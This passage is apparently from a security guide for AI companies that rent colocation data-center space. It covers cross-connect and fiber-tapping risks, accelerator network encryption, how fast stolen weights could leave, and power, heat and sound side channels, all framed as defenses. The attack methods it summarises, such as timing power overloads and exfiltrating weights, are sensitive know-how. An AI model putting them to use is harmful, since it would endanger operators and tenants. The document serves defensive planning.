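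A tenant cannot wipe a drive that no longer works. If the drive was encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere, destroying the key makes the data unreadable. If it was not encrypted, the data leaves the building with the drive unless the drive is physically destroyed first, and the certificate of destruction takes about 30 days on average to arrive. The tenant's own staff should crush or shred any drive that has held secret weights before it leaves the site, or watch a contractor do it.

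People may also enter the enclosure to remove ordinary waste. Equinix's *Cleaning and Waste Removal Services* include paid cleaning inside cages and under their floors. The company empties small bins daily at no charge if tenants put them outside the cage, so cleaners don't have to enter to collect them. Tenants may leave up to two empty boxes in the unpacking room but should remove the labels first.

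## Connecting the cluster through meet-me rooms and shared cable routes

Data also leaves the enclosure over optical fiber that runs through rooms and cable trays the tenant shares with others. A tenant that watches every repair in its cage may still never see the technician working next to its cables in the meet-me room. That technician could unplug the wrong cable by mistake, and someone malicious could copy the traffic.

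### How a tenant gets a connection

These steps combine an outline by SCTG, a data center provider, with the rules in Equinix's *Demarcations*.

1. A network carrier brings its fiber into the building and ends it at a panel in its own rack in the meet-me room.
2. The tenant orders a circuit from the carrier. The carrier replies with a letter of authorization, which names the rack, panel and port where the circuit ends.
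3. The tenant orders a cross-connect from the operator and attaches the letter.
4. The operator's technician runs the cross-connect from the carrier's port to the tenant's demarcation panel, where the operator's cabling ends and the tenant's begins.
5. The tenant connects the panel to its own network equipment, or pays Equinix a flat fee to do it.

The letter shows that the carrier has agreed to the connection, but it also reveals a location. The digital version described in Equinix's *Terms and Definitions* lists the building, cage, cabinet and ports, so a tenant that lets another company connect to its panel tells that company where its equipment is.

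Equinix doesn't always ask for a letter of authorization (LOA). Its *Order Without an LOA* explains how a customer can pick the other party from a list instead. A tenant should ask how Equinix confirms that the other party agrees, and whether anyone could order a connection to the tenant's panel this way.

The technician may also use the wrong port. In a 2019 mailing-list exchange, a network engineer complained that Equinix's technicians ignored the ports specified in the letters and plugged cables into random ones, though this is only one customer's experience. Schmidt (2019), in *Re: Equinix*, advised ordering through the portal, where customers choose the exact positions. A dead link is usually only a nuisance, but a cable in the wrong port could also lead to another customer's equipment, so the tenant should confirm who is at the far end before sending any data.

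In shared rows, Equinix puts the demarcation panel inside the cabinet. In a private cage, the panel can stand just inside the mesh, hang above the cabinets or sit in the mesh. Technicians can reach a panel in the mesh from outside, so fewer people need to enter the cage, but anyone in the aisle can also reach the tenant's connections. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a cluster with secret weights if the tenant encrypts everything that passes through the panel.

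### Who may enter the meet-me room

Stack Infrastructure's *Meet Me Room Policy, Rules, and Regulations* (2025) requires visitors to the room to have approval from the carrier or tenant they work for, present a badge, and pass a biometric check. Stack asks for 48 hours' notice and must approve a written description of the work. It forbids photography and unauthorized network connections.

| Part of the route | Who normally works on it |
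|---|---|
| Carrier's rack in the meet-me room | The carrier's technicians, after Stack's guards give them access |
| Tenant's panel in the meet-me room | Stack's technicians; the tenant only with Stack's permission |
| Cross-connects | The operator's technicians |
| Demarcation panel | The operator on one side, the tenant on the other |
| Cables from there to the tenant's machines | The tenant, or the operator's technicians for a fee |

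Stack promises to escort everyone who enters, but elsewhere in its policy it only reserves the right to stay while they work, so a tenant should ask whether the escort stays for the whole visit. Stack keeps camera recordings for 93 days and allows a limited review after a specific event, so a tenant needs to note the exact time of any unexplained interruption.

Operators also restrict access to the cables outside the room. Oso Grande's *Meet-Me Room & Cross-Connects* bars customers with no more than a few cabinets from the cable trays and the spaces above the ceiling and under the floor. This keeps neighbors away from a tenant's cables, but the tenant needs the operator's help to inspect them.

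In some buildings, another company runs the main meet-me room. Equinix's *Extended Cross Connects* explains that this company then makes the final connection to the carrier. The tenant has to check that company's access rules as well as Equinix's.

### Disconnection by mistake

On April 15, 2020, the internet company Cloudflare asked technicians to remove old equipment from a cabinet in one of its two core data centers. The cabinet also held the panel for all the cables linking the site to Cloudflare's other data centers. According to Cloudflare (2020), a technician disconnected those cables within three minutes. Customers could not log in to their dashboards or change their settings for more than four hours.

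Cloudflare had bought links from different carriers to different data centers, but they all passed through that one panel. The company also lost time working out which cables the technicians should reconnect first. It decided to spread the links across the building, label them clearly and tell technicians which cables to leave alone. An AI tenant can take the same steps before its cluster goes live.

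During such an outage, a training run that already has its data inside the enclosure could probably continue, but a service that handles user requests would go offline at once.

A fire or flood in the only meet-me room could cut every link in the building. Digital Edge's *Data Center Cross Connects* says some sites therefore have two rooms, on separate floors or in separate fire compartments. Published accounts of an entire room failing seem to be rare, so accidents like Cloudflare's are probably more common.

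### Copying traffic from the fiber

The best-known case of copying involved private links between data centers. DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013) reports that leaked documents, published by the Washington Post that October, suggested the American and British intelligence agencies NSA and GCHQ had secretly intercepted fiber links used by Google and Yahoo. The digital rights group EFF thought the companies had probably left the traffic unencrypted because they considered dedicated links secure. Google said it was not aware of the interception and was extending encryption to more of its links, according to TechRadar's *NSA reportedly broke into Google, Yahoo data center links to collect info*.

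A cross-connect cable carries only one tenant's traffic, but it runs through spaces where other people work.

An operator may also have to allow copying that it opposes. DE-CIX, which runs an exchange in Frankfurt where networks pass traffic to each other, sued Germany's foreign intelligence agency, the BND, in 2016 for copying its customers' data. Data Center Dynamics (2018) reports that a federal court dismissed the case on May 30, 2018, and DE-CIX then went to the constitutional court. According to Fortune (2020), DE-CIX complained that the BND was taking all the traffic when it was supposed to monitor only a fifth. A 2016 law then removed that limit. In May 2020 the constitutional court ruled that the law wrongly denied constitutional privacy protection to foreigners abroad.

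Encryption would have protected the content in both cases, as long as the agencies did not have the keys. But someone in the middle of a connection can get around it. The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* describes a suspected interception in 2023 at Hetzner and Linode, two hosting companies in Germany. The target was jabber.ru, a messaging service with servers at both.

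A certificate is a digital document used to verify a server's identity. Users of jabber.ru received a certificate that was not on its servers, which let someone between them and the service decrypt their messages. The researchers confirmed 90 days of interception and thought it might have lasted six months. They believed the German authorities had ordered it, but neither the government nor the companies had confirmed this when The Record reported the story.

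The interception was discovered because the certificate expired. The only unusual entry in the Hetzner server's system log was a 19-second loss of its network link on July 18, according to ValdikSS (2023), a researcher who worked on the investigation. That was about three months before the discovery, roughly matching the 90 days of confirmed interception.

A carrier or operator could redirect a colocation tenant's traffic much as Jabber.ru's was redirected, although Jabber.ru was not a colocation tenant. A tenant can guard against this with an encrypted tunnel between its own sites, with each end accepting only keys the tenant has issued. It should also encrypt the weights before sending them to the cluster, so that anyone who breaks the tunnel cannot read them. Members of the public who use the tenant's service cannot install its keys, so the tenant also has to watch for certificates it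 did not request.

Encryption doesn't hide how much data passes or when, so the carrier and anyone who taps the fiber can see both. The volume might show when a service is busy or when the tenant moves a new model to the site. Most tenants can accept this, since hiding it would mean filling every gap in traffic with meaningless data.

### Traffic between the accelerators

An AI cluster has a second network, which connects its accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) to each other. Chips in the same rack may use NVIDIA's NVLink, while racks connect through InfiniBand or fast Ethernet, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST. During training, the chips exchange gradients (the corrections calculated at each step) and updated weights. They also send checkpoints (saved copies of the model) to storage.

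Tenants usually encrypt traffic to the outside, but they may leave the cluster's internal network unencrypted for speed. That is reasonable when every cable stays inside a locked enclosure. If the cluster spans two cages or floors, the same unencrypted traffic runs through shared cable trays. Traffic to storage may be the most valuable to copy, because a single checkpoint can contain all of a model's weights.

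Operators make it easy to split a cluster. According to Equinix's *Cross Connect*, the company sells links between a customer's separate cages in bundles of at least 12, and charges for installation but not by the month. Equinix also sells links between buildings up to about 10 km apart. Distance within a building adds little cost or delay. Liu and colleagues put the price of a 150-meter, 200 Gbps (gigabits per second) cable at about $500 and the delay over 200 meters at about a millionth of a second. A tenant that cannot find enough space in one hall may therefore be willing to use two.

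### What current equipment encrypts

| Connection | Encryption | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink within a Blackwell server or Vera Rubin rack | Yes, in confidential mode | 10 to 13 percent slower training in a test of one Blackwell server |
| InfiniBand between racks | Not from its built-in keys | NVIDIA says encrypting every byte can affect speed |
| Ethernet with MACsec or IPsec | Yes | Can handle terabits per second, but hard to manage across a large cluster |
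| Ethernet with NVIDIA's DOCA software | Yes, end to end | Up to 800 Gbps, according to NVIDIA |
| Ultra Ethernet | Available, end to end | No published measurement for a large cluster |

The Vera Rubin encryption covers a rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat, but stops at the edge of the rack. NVIDIA uses InfiniBand or its Spectrum-X Ethernet to connect racks, so a tenant has to arrange encryption for those links separately.

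An assessor could mistake InfiniBand's "keys" for encryption keys. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* states that they control which devices may take part in the network but do not encrypt data. For example, each partition key is a 16-bit number sent with the message, and the receiving equipment discards the message if the number is wrong. This stops a server from reaching parts of the network that are closed to it, but someone who copies light from the fiber can still read the message.

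NVIDIA's security guide also recommends giving the network a list of the devices that should be on each port. The network can then refuse to configure an unexpected device. A tap that only listens would not appear as a device, so the list does not replace encryption either.

Adding encryption to InfiniBand is difficult because its hardware achieves its speed by bypassing the part of the operating system where many encryption and monitoring tools work (Diamond, 2022, *Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption*). A tenant that has to split a cluster between enclosures should therefore consider Ethernet for the links between them.

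Two established methods can encrypt Ethernet traffic: MACsec between two directly connected ports, and IPsec across several network hops. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* says both can handle terabits per second but lack features that large AI networks need. Those missing features matter less for a few dozen links between two cages than for thousands of connections across a whole cluster. MACsec suits the links between cages well, provided that the equipment at both ends is inside the tenant's enclosures, because that equipment decrypts the data when it arrives.

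Newer products aim to encrypt the whole network. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports NVIDIA's figure of 800 Gbps for DOCA, a maximum speed that does not show how much a training run would slow down. Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard first published in June 2025, includes end-to-end encryption. heise online's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* adds that machines can share a group key, in which case every machine in the group trusts all the others. Smaller groups would limit the damage if an intruder took over one server.

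A tenant that tests how much confidential computing slows its workload should also test how much network encryption slows it. That test needs several racks, because a single server sends little or no traffic over these links.

### Defenses in order of effort

Keeping the whole accelerator network inside one enclosure takes the least effort if the tenant decides to do so before signing the contract. Checkpoint storage should be there too. If a cluster has to fill two neighboring halls, the operator may be able to avoid the shared trays by running the cables straight through the wall between them.

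Any link that leaves the enclosure needs encryption, including backup links and the network administrators use. Encryption can't stop someone from unplugging a cable, but it protects the data wherever the cable runs, so the tenant doesn't have to trust everyone who enters the meet-me room with it.

Locked or alarmed conduit, a closed pipe around the cable, makes tampering and accidents less likely. Stack requires network cables to run inside inner-duct, but this is usually a flexible plastic tube that keeps cables tidy and prevents damage, and someone could cut through it with a knife. The operator generally has to install anything stronger, and Stack manages all new conduit into and out of its meet-me rooms. The tenant should ask for alarms to reach its own security team as well as the operator's guards. Few tenants need locked or alarmed conduit if they encrypt the link, although the draft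 SL5 standard for protecting AI from the most capable state agencies covers both protected conduit and bandwidth limits.

Two separate routes protect against outages. SF Compute requires at least two internet connections on different routes but treats a second meet-me room as optional. Using different carriers is not enough, as Cloudflare found. Equinix does not guarantee that two cross-connects inside a building will follow different paths. For links between its buildings, it sells a backup that takes a separate outside route. At most sites, the main and backup cables are at least 20 feet apart where they reach the building's manhole. The tenant should ask for a drawing that shows both routes from the street to its own panels, and have someone walk as much of them as the operator allows. A second route does not protect against eavesdropping, and it adds another cable whose traffic could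 be copied.

Monitoring light levels needs no construction, but it must be continuous. Many optical transceivers, the parts that connect a fiber to a switch, report how much light they receive. A tap that diverts half the light lowers the level by 3 decibels, which is easy to see. One that diverts 1 percent lowers it by only about 0.04 decibels, which normal variation could hide, so a steady reading does not rule out a tap.

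Brief interruptions may be easier to spot. The tenant should record every link outage, even one lasting a few seconds, and ask the operator and carrier to explain it. At jabber.ru, an alert for the 19-second outage might have prompted questions three months earlier.

### How quickly the weights could leave

These defenses do little against an intruder who has taken over a server and sends the weights out through the tenant's own internet connection. The speed of that connection then determines how long the tenant has to react.

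SF Compute requires two 100 Gbps links to the space. Together they can carry 200 gigabits, or 25 gigabytes, per second. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and would take 40 seconds to send out at that rate. At two bytes per weight, it would take 80 seconds.

| Outbound speed | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Gbps (both links) | 40 seconds | 80 seconds |
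| 100 Gbps (one link) | 80 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 10 Gbps | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 Gbps | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 Mbps (megabits per second) | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |

These are minimum times. A real transfer would be slower if the storage was too slow or other traffic was using the links. But even at a tenth of full speed, one terabyte would leave in under seven minutes, probably before anyone could read an alert and decide what to do.

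Guo and Tomlinson mention limiting the speed of inbound and outbound gateways at high-security sites. SF Compute forbids the building's provider to restrict or meter traffic, but a tenant can still set limits on its own equipment. Limiting only outbound traffic lets training data come in at full speed.

The right bandwidth limit depends on the workload. A service that produces text needs little capacity, since 10 Mbps can carry about 1.25 million characters a second before the overhead of encryption and addressing, which can be large for short messages. Images and video need much more. A training cluster may have to send checkpoints to another site, and these are as large as the file a thief would try to steal. The tenant can encrypt the checkpoints, allow fast transfers only to that site's address and keep all other traffic slow.

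The tenant should enforce the speed limit on outgoing data at a gateway that the cluster's ordinary administrators cannot change, because an intruder may be using one of their accounts. The tenant also needs to track the total sent to each destination over days and weeks, since a patient thief could stay below any limit that leaves the service usable.

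## Checking what leaks or fails through shared power and cooling

Even a cluster behind its own locked door, with every outside link encrypted, may share power and cooling equipment with other tenants. A fault in that equipment can stop several tenants at once. A neighbor may also be able to tell how hard the cluster is working from small changes in voltage, heat or noise, a kind of leak engineers call a side channel.

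### From the utility feed to the chiller

Power enters the building from the utility, with generators as backup. It passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the servers running until the generators start. A power distribution unit (PDU) then lowers the voltage and divides the power among the racks, and a power strip in each rack feeds the servers. Circuit breakers cut the power if an overload lasts too long. *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018) puts the capacity of a typical PDU in a large colocation building at 40 to 200 kW, enough for 10 to 50 ordinary racks. A single 240 kW AI rack would need more than one such PDU can supply.

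Almost all of this electricity turns into heat. In an air-cooled hall, air handlers blow cool air toward the racks and pass the heat to chilled water, which carries it to the chillers and then outdoors. With liquid cooling, a coolant picks up heat at the chips and carries it to a coolant distribution unit. The unit has pumps and a heat exchanger, which passes the heat to the building's water without mixing the two liquids.

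The table shows typical arrangements.

| Equipment | Tenant with a cabinet or cage | Tenant with a suite or hall |
|---|---|---|
| Utility feed and generators | Shared | Usually shared |
| UPS | Shared | Sometimes dedicated |
| PDU | Usually shared | Often dedicated |
| Rack power strip | Own | Own |
| Air handlers | Shared | Often dedicated |
| Coolant distribution unit | Own or shared | Usually dedicated |
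| Chilled-water pipes and pumps | Shared | Usually shared |
| Chillers and cooling towers | Shared | Usually shared |

A server with two power cords may still depend on shared equipment upstream of both. Only the operator's electrical and piping drawings show what a particular tenant shares.

### Selling more power than the equipment can deliver

Operators often oversubscribe their power, meaning they sell more than their equipment could deliver if every tenant peaked together. *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) describes selling 120 percent of capacity as the industry standard. It bases this figure on a 2014 lawsuit and a consultant's guide, so the figure may not apply to a new building.

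In the paper's example, shared equipment can deliver 200 kW and the operator sells 240 kW. The contracts limit each tenant's normal use to 80 percent of what it bought, or 192 kW in total, but allow occasional use of the full amount. If every tenant is at its normal limit and one that bought 30 kW jumps from 24 kW to 30 kW, the total reaches 198 kW, and a small peak elsewhere is enough to cause an overload. In one simulated day, ordinary use caused no overloads, but the 30 kW tenant caused five when it deliberately peaked at the worst moments.

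Breakers tolerate a brief overload but can trip if it lasts several minutes. A company that runs its own data center can prevent this by slowing its servers down, but a colocation operator can't do the same because it doesn't control its tenants' servers.

AI training makes oversubscription riskier even if nobody is malicious. Oversubscription works because tenants rarely peak together, but a training run can draw close to its maximum power for weeks. If one tenant had bought 120 of the 240 kW sold and used all of it, the other tenants would have only 80 kW available of the 120 kW they had bought.

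The 80 percent rule is meant to prevent this, but it raises the cost for an AI tenant. Under such a contract, a tenant whose cluster needs 2 MW around the clock would have to buy 2.5 MW. Tenants should therefore check for a limit on continuous use before comparing prices.

### What neighbors could learn from heat, sound and voltage

Mohammad Islam, Shaolei Ren and their colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Riverside, studied whether a malicious tenant could overload shared equipment without breaking its contract. The tenant would need to know when its neighbors were using the most power, and the researchers tried three ways of finding out.

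The 2017 study used heat to estimate how much power neighboring tenants were using. Unless barriers contain it, some hot air drifts from one tenant's racks to another's, so a tenant's intake air gets slightly warmer when its neighbors use more power. Islam and colleagues simulated a hall with 48 racks of 5 kW each, using workload records from Facebook, Baidu and two computing centers. The malicious tenant estimated its neighbors' combined power with an average error of about 3 percent. Sealing the aisles was the best defense, and with 99 percent of the hot air contained, the tenant did only slightly better than by guessing. Varying the temperature of the cooling air barely helped.

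In *Why Some Like It Loud*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018) listened to cooling fans, which spin faster when servers draw more power. They worked in a real university data center, but most of its servers were idle. One rack of 20 servers stood in for one neighbor, and two loudspeakers playing recorded server noise stood in for two more. Their suggested defenses include soundproof racks, which need special cooling; constant fan speeds, which waste energy; and searches for hidden microphones, which can be too small to see.

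The voltage study measured the tiny, rapid ripples that server power supplies create in the voltage. These ripples spread along shared wiring and grow as the servers draw more power. Islam and Ren connected 13 servers to one power strip and divided them among four imaginary tenants. The ripples closely tracked the neighbors' power use, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Filters can weaken the ripples. Supplying servers with direct current would remove the source of the ripples, but Islam and Ren did not expect the industry to switch soon.

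| Channel | Setting | Shared capacity | Opportunities caught | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Simulation only | 200 kW | 54% | 53% |
| Sound | One real rack and two loudspeakers | 13 kW | 54% | 48% |
| Voltage | 13 real servers | 1.25 kW | 64% | 50% |

An opportunity is a period when the malicious tenant could overload the shared equipment for at least five minutes. A tenant that attacked at random times, 10 percent of the time, would catch about 10 percent of these opportunities. The sound and voltage percentages come from year-long simulations built from a day or less of recordings. None of the tests caused an outage.

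The group later studied attacks that overload the cooling. Operators often use power meters to estimate how much heat a tenant produces. Shao, Islam and Ren (2019) pointed out in *A First Look at Thermal Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* that batteries inside a tenant's servers could supply extra power that the meters miss.

In *Heat Behind the Meter*, Shao, Islam and Ren applied this idea to a small 8 kW colocation site. In a year-long simulation, a tenant with a tenth of the capacity caused overheating emergencies more than 3 percent of the time. They also tested a real rack of 14 servers by adding 1.5 kW more heat than the cooling could remove, and the intake air reached nearly 40°C within minutes. When they slowed the servers to reduce the heat, a test web service took almost four times as long to respond.

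Shao and colleagues say operators can detect such attacks fairly easily. They can check for batteries when a tenant moves in, compare temperatures with metered power, and measure the hot air leaving each server. Many AI racks may have legitimate batteries, so recording and metering them is more practical than banning them.

### What carries over to AI clusters

All of these studies used ordinary workloads and equipment much smaller than an AI cluster. After discussions with a large operator, Islam and Ren, two of the researchers, wrote that the heat and sound methods reach only about 5 to 10 meters and can lag by a minute or more. The heat method also needs a hall without containment, and Equinix now requires containment in every new deployment. Liquid cooling should weaken the sound method, because liquid-cooled servers need less airflow from fans.

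The voltage method is more likely to matter, since the signal travels through the wiring and takes only about a second to analyze. But the servers in the test had power supplies of at most 495 W, while SF Compute's requirements allow about 15.6 kW per AI server. Larger power supplies may use a different circuit that produces weaker ripples over a wider range of frequencies. Islam and Ren expected their method to work on these too, but did not test them. To represent a large building, they made 50 slightly altered copies of their measurements and simulated the rest.

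No independent team appears to have repeated these tests in a large commercial colocation building. The 2021 review *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* describes current methods of detecting heat attacks as weak, but its evidence comes from earlier studies. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to what a neighbor could achieve against a modern AI cluster.

AI training could also be easier to recognize than the workloads in these studies because the chips compute together, then pause together to exchange results or save a copy of the model. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports that these shifts can change power use across a data center by tens of megawatts. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that batteries can smooth out the swings. Batteries inside the tenant's racks could hide some of the pattern from neighbors, while batteries beside the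 building's main supply would protect the grid but leave the swings visible on the wiring between the batteries and the racks.

A neighbor on the same PDU could probably tell when a tenant is training a model, given the voltage results and the size of the power swings, though nobody appears to have demonstrated this on an AI cluster. The neighbor might learn when a run starts, stops or crashes, which could interest a competitor. The operator needs no side channel to learn the same things, because it already meters each tenant's power. A tenant that wants to keep its training schedule secret should therefore ask who can see those readings.

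**Learning about the model.** The evidence that a neighboring tenant could learn about a model from power measurements is much weaker. *SleepWalk* (2025), a paper on power side channels, cites *DeepTheft*, a 2024 paper on using power measurements to steal the architecture of neural networks (how their parts are arranged). But at least two of the other attacks *SleepWalk* cites measure power with software, which requires access to the target machine. A neighboring tenant would see only the combined load of hundreds or thousands of chips. The time between dips in that load might show how long each training step takes, which is a modest clue about the model.

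Copying the weights this way is not plausible. The voltage test produced about one power-use estimate per second, so 90 days of monitoring would produce fewer than eight million, while a large model may have a trillion weights.

**Causing an outage** has the best support of the three, and NIST's draft on AI data centers mentions power and thermal attacks between tenants. Islam and colleagues calculated that if overloads occurred 5 percent of the time, expected downtime would rise from 0.44 to 6.6 hours a year at a site with two complete power paths, and from 29 to 465 hours a year at a site with no spare equipment.

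The 5 percent figure roughly matches their simulation, in which the malicious tenant acted up to 10 percent of the time and succeeded in about half its attempts. But it would mean more than 2,600 ten-minute overloads a year. An operator that monitors its equipment should notice long before then that the same tenant keeps peaking at the worst moments.

Attacking the equipment behind a large AI cluster would also be expensive. In the 2017 simulation, the malicious tenant had bought an eighth of the power sold. If shared equipment can deliver 4 MW and the operator sells 4.8 MW, an eighth is 600 kW. At the simulation's assumed price of $150 per kilowatt a month, that would cost $90,000 a month, excluding servers. A state agency or a determined competitor could afford it, but an accidental overload seems more likely, for example when two AI tenants start large training runs at the same time.

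### Who can reach the building controls

Operators control pumps, valves, chillers and parts of the electrical system through a computer system, often called a building management system. The operator's engineers use it on site or from a central control room. Equipment makers and maintenance contractors may also connect remotely. Tenants normally see only readings, if anything, so a neighboring tenant would usually have to break into the system to change its settings.

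Someone who controls this system could overheat a hall or, at some sites, cut its power without going near the tenant's enclosure. Neither would directly reveal the model weights, but the resulting outage could hide tampering, so the tenant should respond as it would to any unexplained restart.

The 2021 review warns that attackers could break into temperature-monitoring systems. In 2013, security researchers got into the building controls of a Google office in Sydney through outdated software. However, no public report appears to describe an attacker shutting down a colocation building this way.

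Mistakes have had similar effects. In October 2023, cooling failed at an Equinix data center in Singapore, disrupting services at two tenant banks, DBS and Citibank. Singapore's government later told parliament that a contractor working on an upgrade had wrongly sent a signal to close valves on the chilled-water tanks. About 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed, and both banks had trouble switching to their backup sites. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center near Chicago stopped trading at the exchange company CME for about ten hours.

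A liquid-cooled AI cluster has less time to react when cooling fails than a bank's air-cooled servers. If a 240 kW rack is cooled by 200 liters of circulating water and the heat exchanger stops working, the water would warm by about 17°C in a minute. The chips would slow down or switch off to prevent damage, but the training run could lose all progress since its last checkpoint. The cluster should save its work and reduce its power automatically when the coolant gets too warm or flows too slowly, without waiting for the operator to call.

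### What to ask and what to dedicate

A tenant should ask the operator these questions before signing:

- How many other tenants use the same PDU, UPS and cooling loop as the cluster?
- How much power can that equipment deliver with one unit out of service, and how much has the operator sold?
- May the cluster draw its full power continuously?
- Has the operator approved the size and speed of the cluster's power swings, and where are the batteries that smooth them?
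- Do the coolant pumps run on UPS power, and how long can cooling continue if the chillers stop?
- Who can change the building controls remotely, and does a second person have to approve important changes?
- Who can see the cluster's power readings, and how long does the operator keep them?
- When did the operator last test the backup systems at a load close to the cluster's?

The operator may refuse to name the other tenants, but it can say how many there are and how much power they have bought. Vague answers about total capacity should worry the tenant more than a refusal to give names, because the risk of an overload depends on that capacity.

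A dedicated PDU is usually the first thing worth paying for. The ripples in Islam and Ren's test came mainly from current flowing between the UPS and the shared PDU, so they should be much harder for a neighbor to measure if each tenant has its own PDU. Separate PDUs also keep a neighbor's overload from tripping the tenant's PDU breaker. A 2 MW cluster would fill at least ten PDUs of the size Islam and Ren describe, so the operator may have little reason to share them.

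Dedicated coolant distribution units come next for a liquid-cooled cluster. They prevent a neighbor's leak or maintenance work from affecting the cluster's own loop, but the cluster still depends on the building's chilled water. The tenant should have at least one more unit than it needs, so that a failed pump doesn't stop a training run.

A dedicated UPS makes sense for a cluster large enough to use most of its capacity. A smaller tenant can instead ask the operator to promise in writing not to oversubscribe the UPS it uses. Dedicated generators and chillers are rarely worth the cost for a tenant that shares the building. Such a tenant needs spare units and regular tests more than exclusive use of the equipment.

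The tenant should also install its own power, temperature and coolant-flow sensors inside the enclosure and have them alert its staff directly. The sensors cost very little compared with the servers. If the operator blames an outage on cooling but the tenant's sensors show normal temperatures until the servers lost power, the tenant has good reason to inspect those servers for tampering.

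## Vetting the neighbors and the landlord, and writing the contract

A tenant shares the building's corridors, cables and power with companies it did not choose and often cannot name. The landlord can change through a sale or bankruptcy, and the police can arrive with a warrant for someone else's servers. A tenant can do little about any of this after moving in, so it should investigate before signing and get the most important promises into the contract.

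### What a tenant can find out about its neighbors

Operators keep their customer lists private. Shah and Feldman want any company with advanced AI systems to know its neighbors, but they write that landlords "rarely advertise who else is on the floor". The secrecy also benefits tenants, because an operator that named the neighbors to one tenant would probably have to name that tenant to the neighbors.

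The operator may not know everyone either, since a tenant can rent out its servers to customers who have customers of their own. DigitalOne, a small Swiss hosting company, leased data center space in Virginia. Its chief executive, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011), said most of its customers were themselves hosts for hundreds or thousands of smaller ones. Few such customers ever enter the building, though, so a tenant should ask mainly about the companies whose staff do:

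- How many other companies' staff can reach the enclosure's door without an escort?
- Does any tenant on the floor sublet space or rent out its servers?
- Does the operator check who owns each tenant, and does it repeat the check later?
- Does a company from any country on the tenant's list own or control a neighbor?
- Will the operator tell the tenant if any of these answers changes?

An operator can answer all of these questions without naming anyone. The operator's promise to report changes matters most, because a new neighbor can move in the week after the tenant signs.

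### The argument that shared buildings invite espionage

Sara Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Tal Feldman is a law student who built AI tools for federal agencies. In their September 2026 article, they argue that a Chinese company could steal an American company's AI models by renting space in the same building. The table breaks their argument into steps.

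| Step | What Shah and Feldman offer | How well supported it is |
|---|---|---|
| Shared buildings hold valuable model weights | A general statement | Plausible, though the largest clusters tend to fill whole buildings |
| American and Chinese companies rent space in the same buildings | Both are expanding in Southeast Asia, where space is scarce | Inferred; they name no such building |
| Chinese tenants might have to spy for their government | A reference to China's intelligence laws | The laws exist, but they give no example involving a data center |
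| A neighbor or technician could plant a device or swap a part | A description of how regular access might help | Inferred; tests show what a device can do inside a server, not that a neighbor could get it there |
| Tampering is easier abroad | Weaker oversight and no American regulators | Inferred; they compare no countries |

Shah and Feldman's only case is a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. US officials, who feared surveillance of the base, shut it down in 2024. The article does not describe the site as a shared building, and it cites no theft or tampering by a neighboring tenant.

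They also warn that an American company could be training its most advanced models inches from a Chinese tenant's rack. That could happen only in a shared row of cabinets, where a large training cluster is unlikely to be. A smaller cluster running a finished model is a more realistic target, and it may hold the same weights.

Some of the digital risks attributed to colocation apply more to cloud computing. A flaw in virtualization software can expose one customer's data to another on the same server, but a colocation tenant normally has its servers to itself. Flaws in the building's management and cooling systems are more relevant because tenants share those systems.

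Operators and their advisers argue that shared sites give companies the space they need without taking away their control. The law firm Morgan Lewis' guide to colocation contracts, *Activating the Colo Model*, calls colocation faster and more cost-effective than building a data center, and notes that customers keep control of their equipment. AI tenants are also pushing security standards up. The law firm BCLP reports in *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements* (2026) that leases and colocation agreements now contain highly detailed security requirements, including biometric readers, crash barriers and fences that are hard to climb.

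These advantages explain why a tenant might accept the risk of a hostile neighbor, but they do not remove it. The article gives good reason to ask who the neighbors are and to pay for a strong enclosure. It does not show that a Chinese neighbor is a more likely threat than a bribed technician. A spy agency could also rent the space through a company with no visible link to its country, so a tenant could still be at risk even if every neighbor appears to be American.

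### When the landlord changes

The best-documented dispute over a data center's owner began at Global Switch's two data centers in the Sydney suburb of Ultimo, which held sensitive Australian defense and intelligence files. In December 2016 Global Switch's parent company accepted A$4 billion from a Chinese consortium for a 49 percent stake. The New Daily's *Defence files to be moved out of data hub after Chinese buy-in* (2017) reported that the Defence Department was preparing to spend up to A$200 million on moving out, despite the company's assurances that the files were secure.

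Defence took much longer to leave Global Switch than planned. The dates below come mainly from iTnews' *Defence vacates Global Switch a year ahead of lease expiry*, and the cost of the extension comes from iTnews' *Defence delays Global Switch data centre exit by up to five years*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | The consortium buys 49 percent |
| 2017 | The department makes a plan to leave by 2020 |
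| 2019 | The Chinese stake grows to almost full ownership |
| May 2020 | The department finishes removing its most sensitive data |
| October 2020 | It extends its stay by up to five years, for A$53.5 million |
| June 2024 | The last of its data is out |

In February 2021 the Defence Department's secretary, Moriarty (2021), said the department still had full operational control of its data in Ultimo. He listed round-the-clock guards, cameras, alarms and a security team that watched the department's networks. The government had also set conditions on how Global Switch ran the site. Moriarty said such conditions can restrict the role of non-citizens and require staff vetting.

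None of these accounts reports that anyone stole data or tampered with equipment, so the Global Switch case shows only how seriously one government took the risk of Chinese ownership. The buildings returned to Australian ownership some months after the department had left.

The first sale was for less than half of the company, so a tenant whose contract let it leave only after a "change of control" might not have been able to leave until 2019, more than two years later. The clause should cover sales of the operator or any parent company, including sales of large minority stakes.

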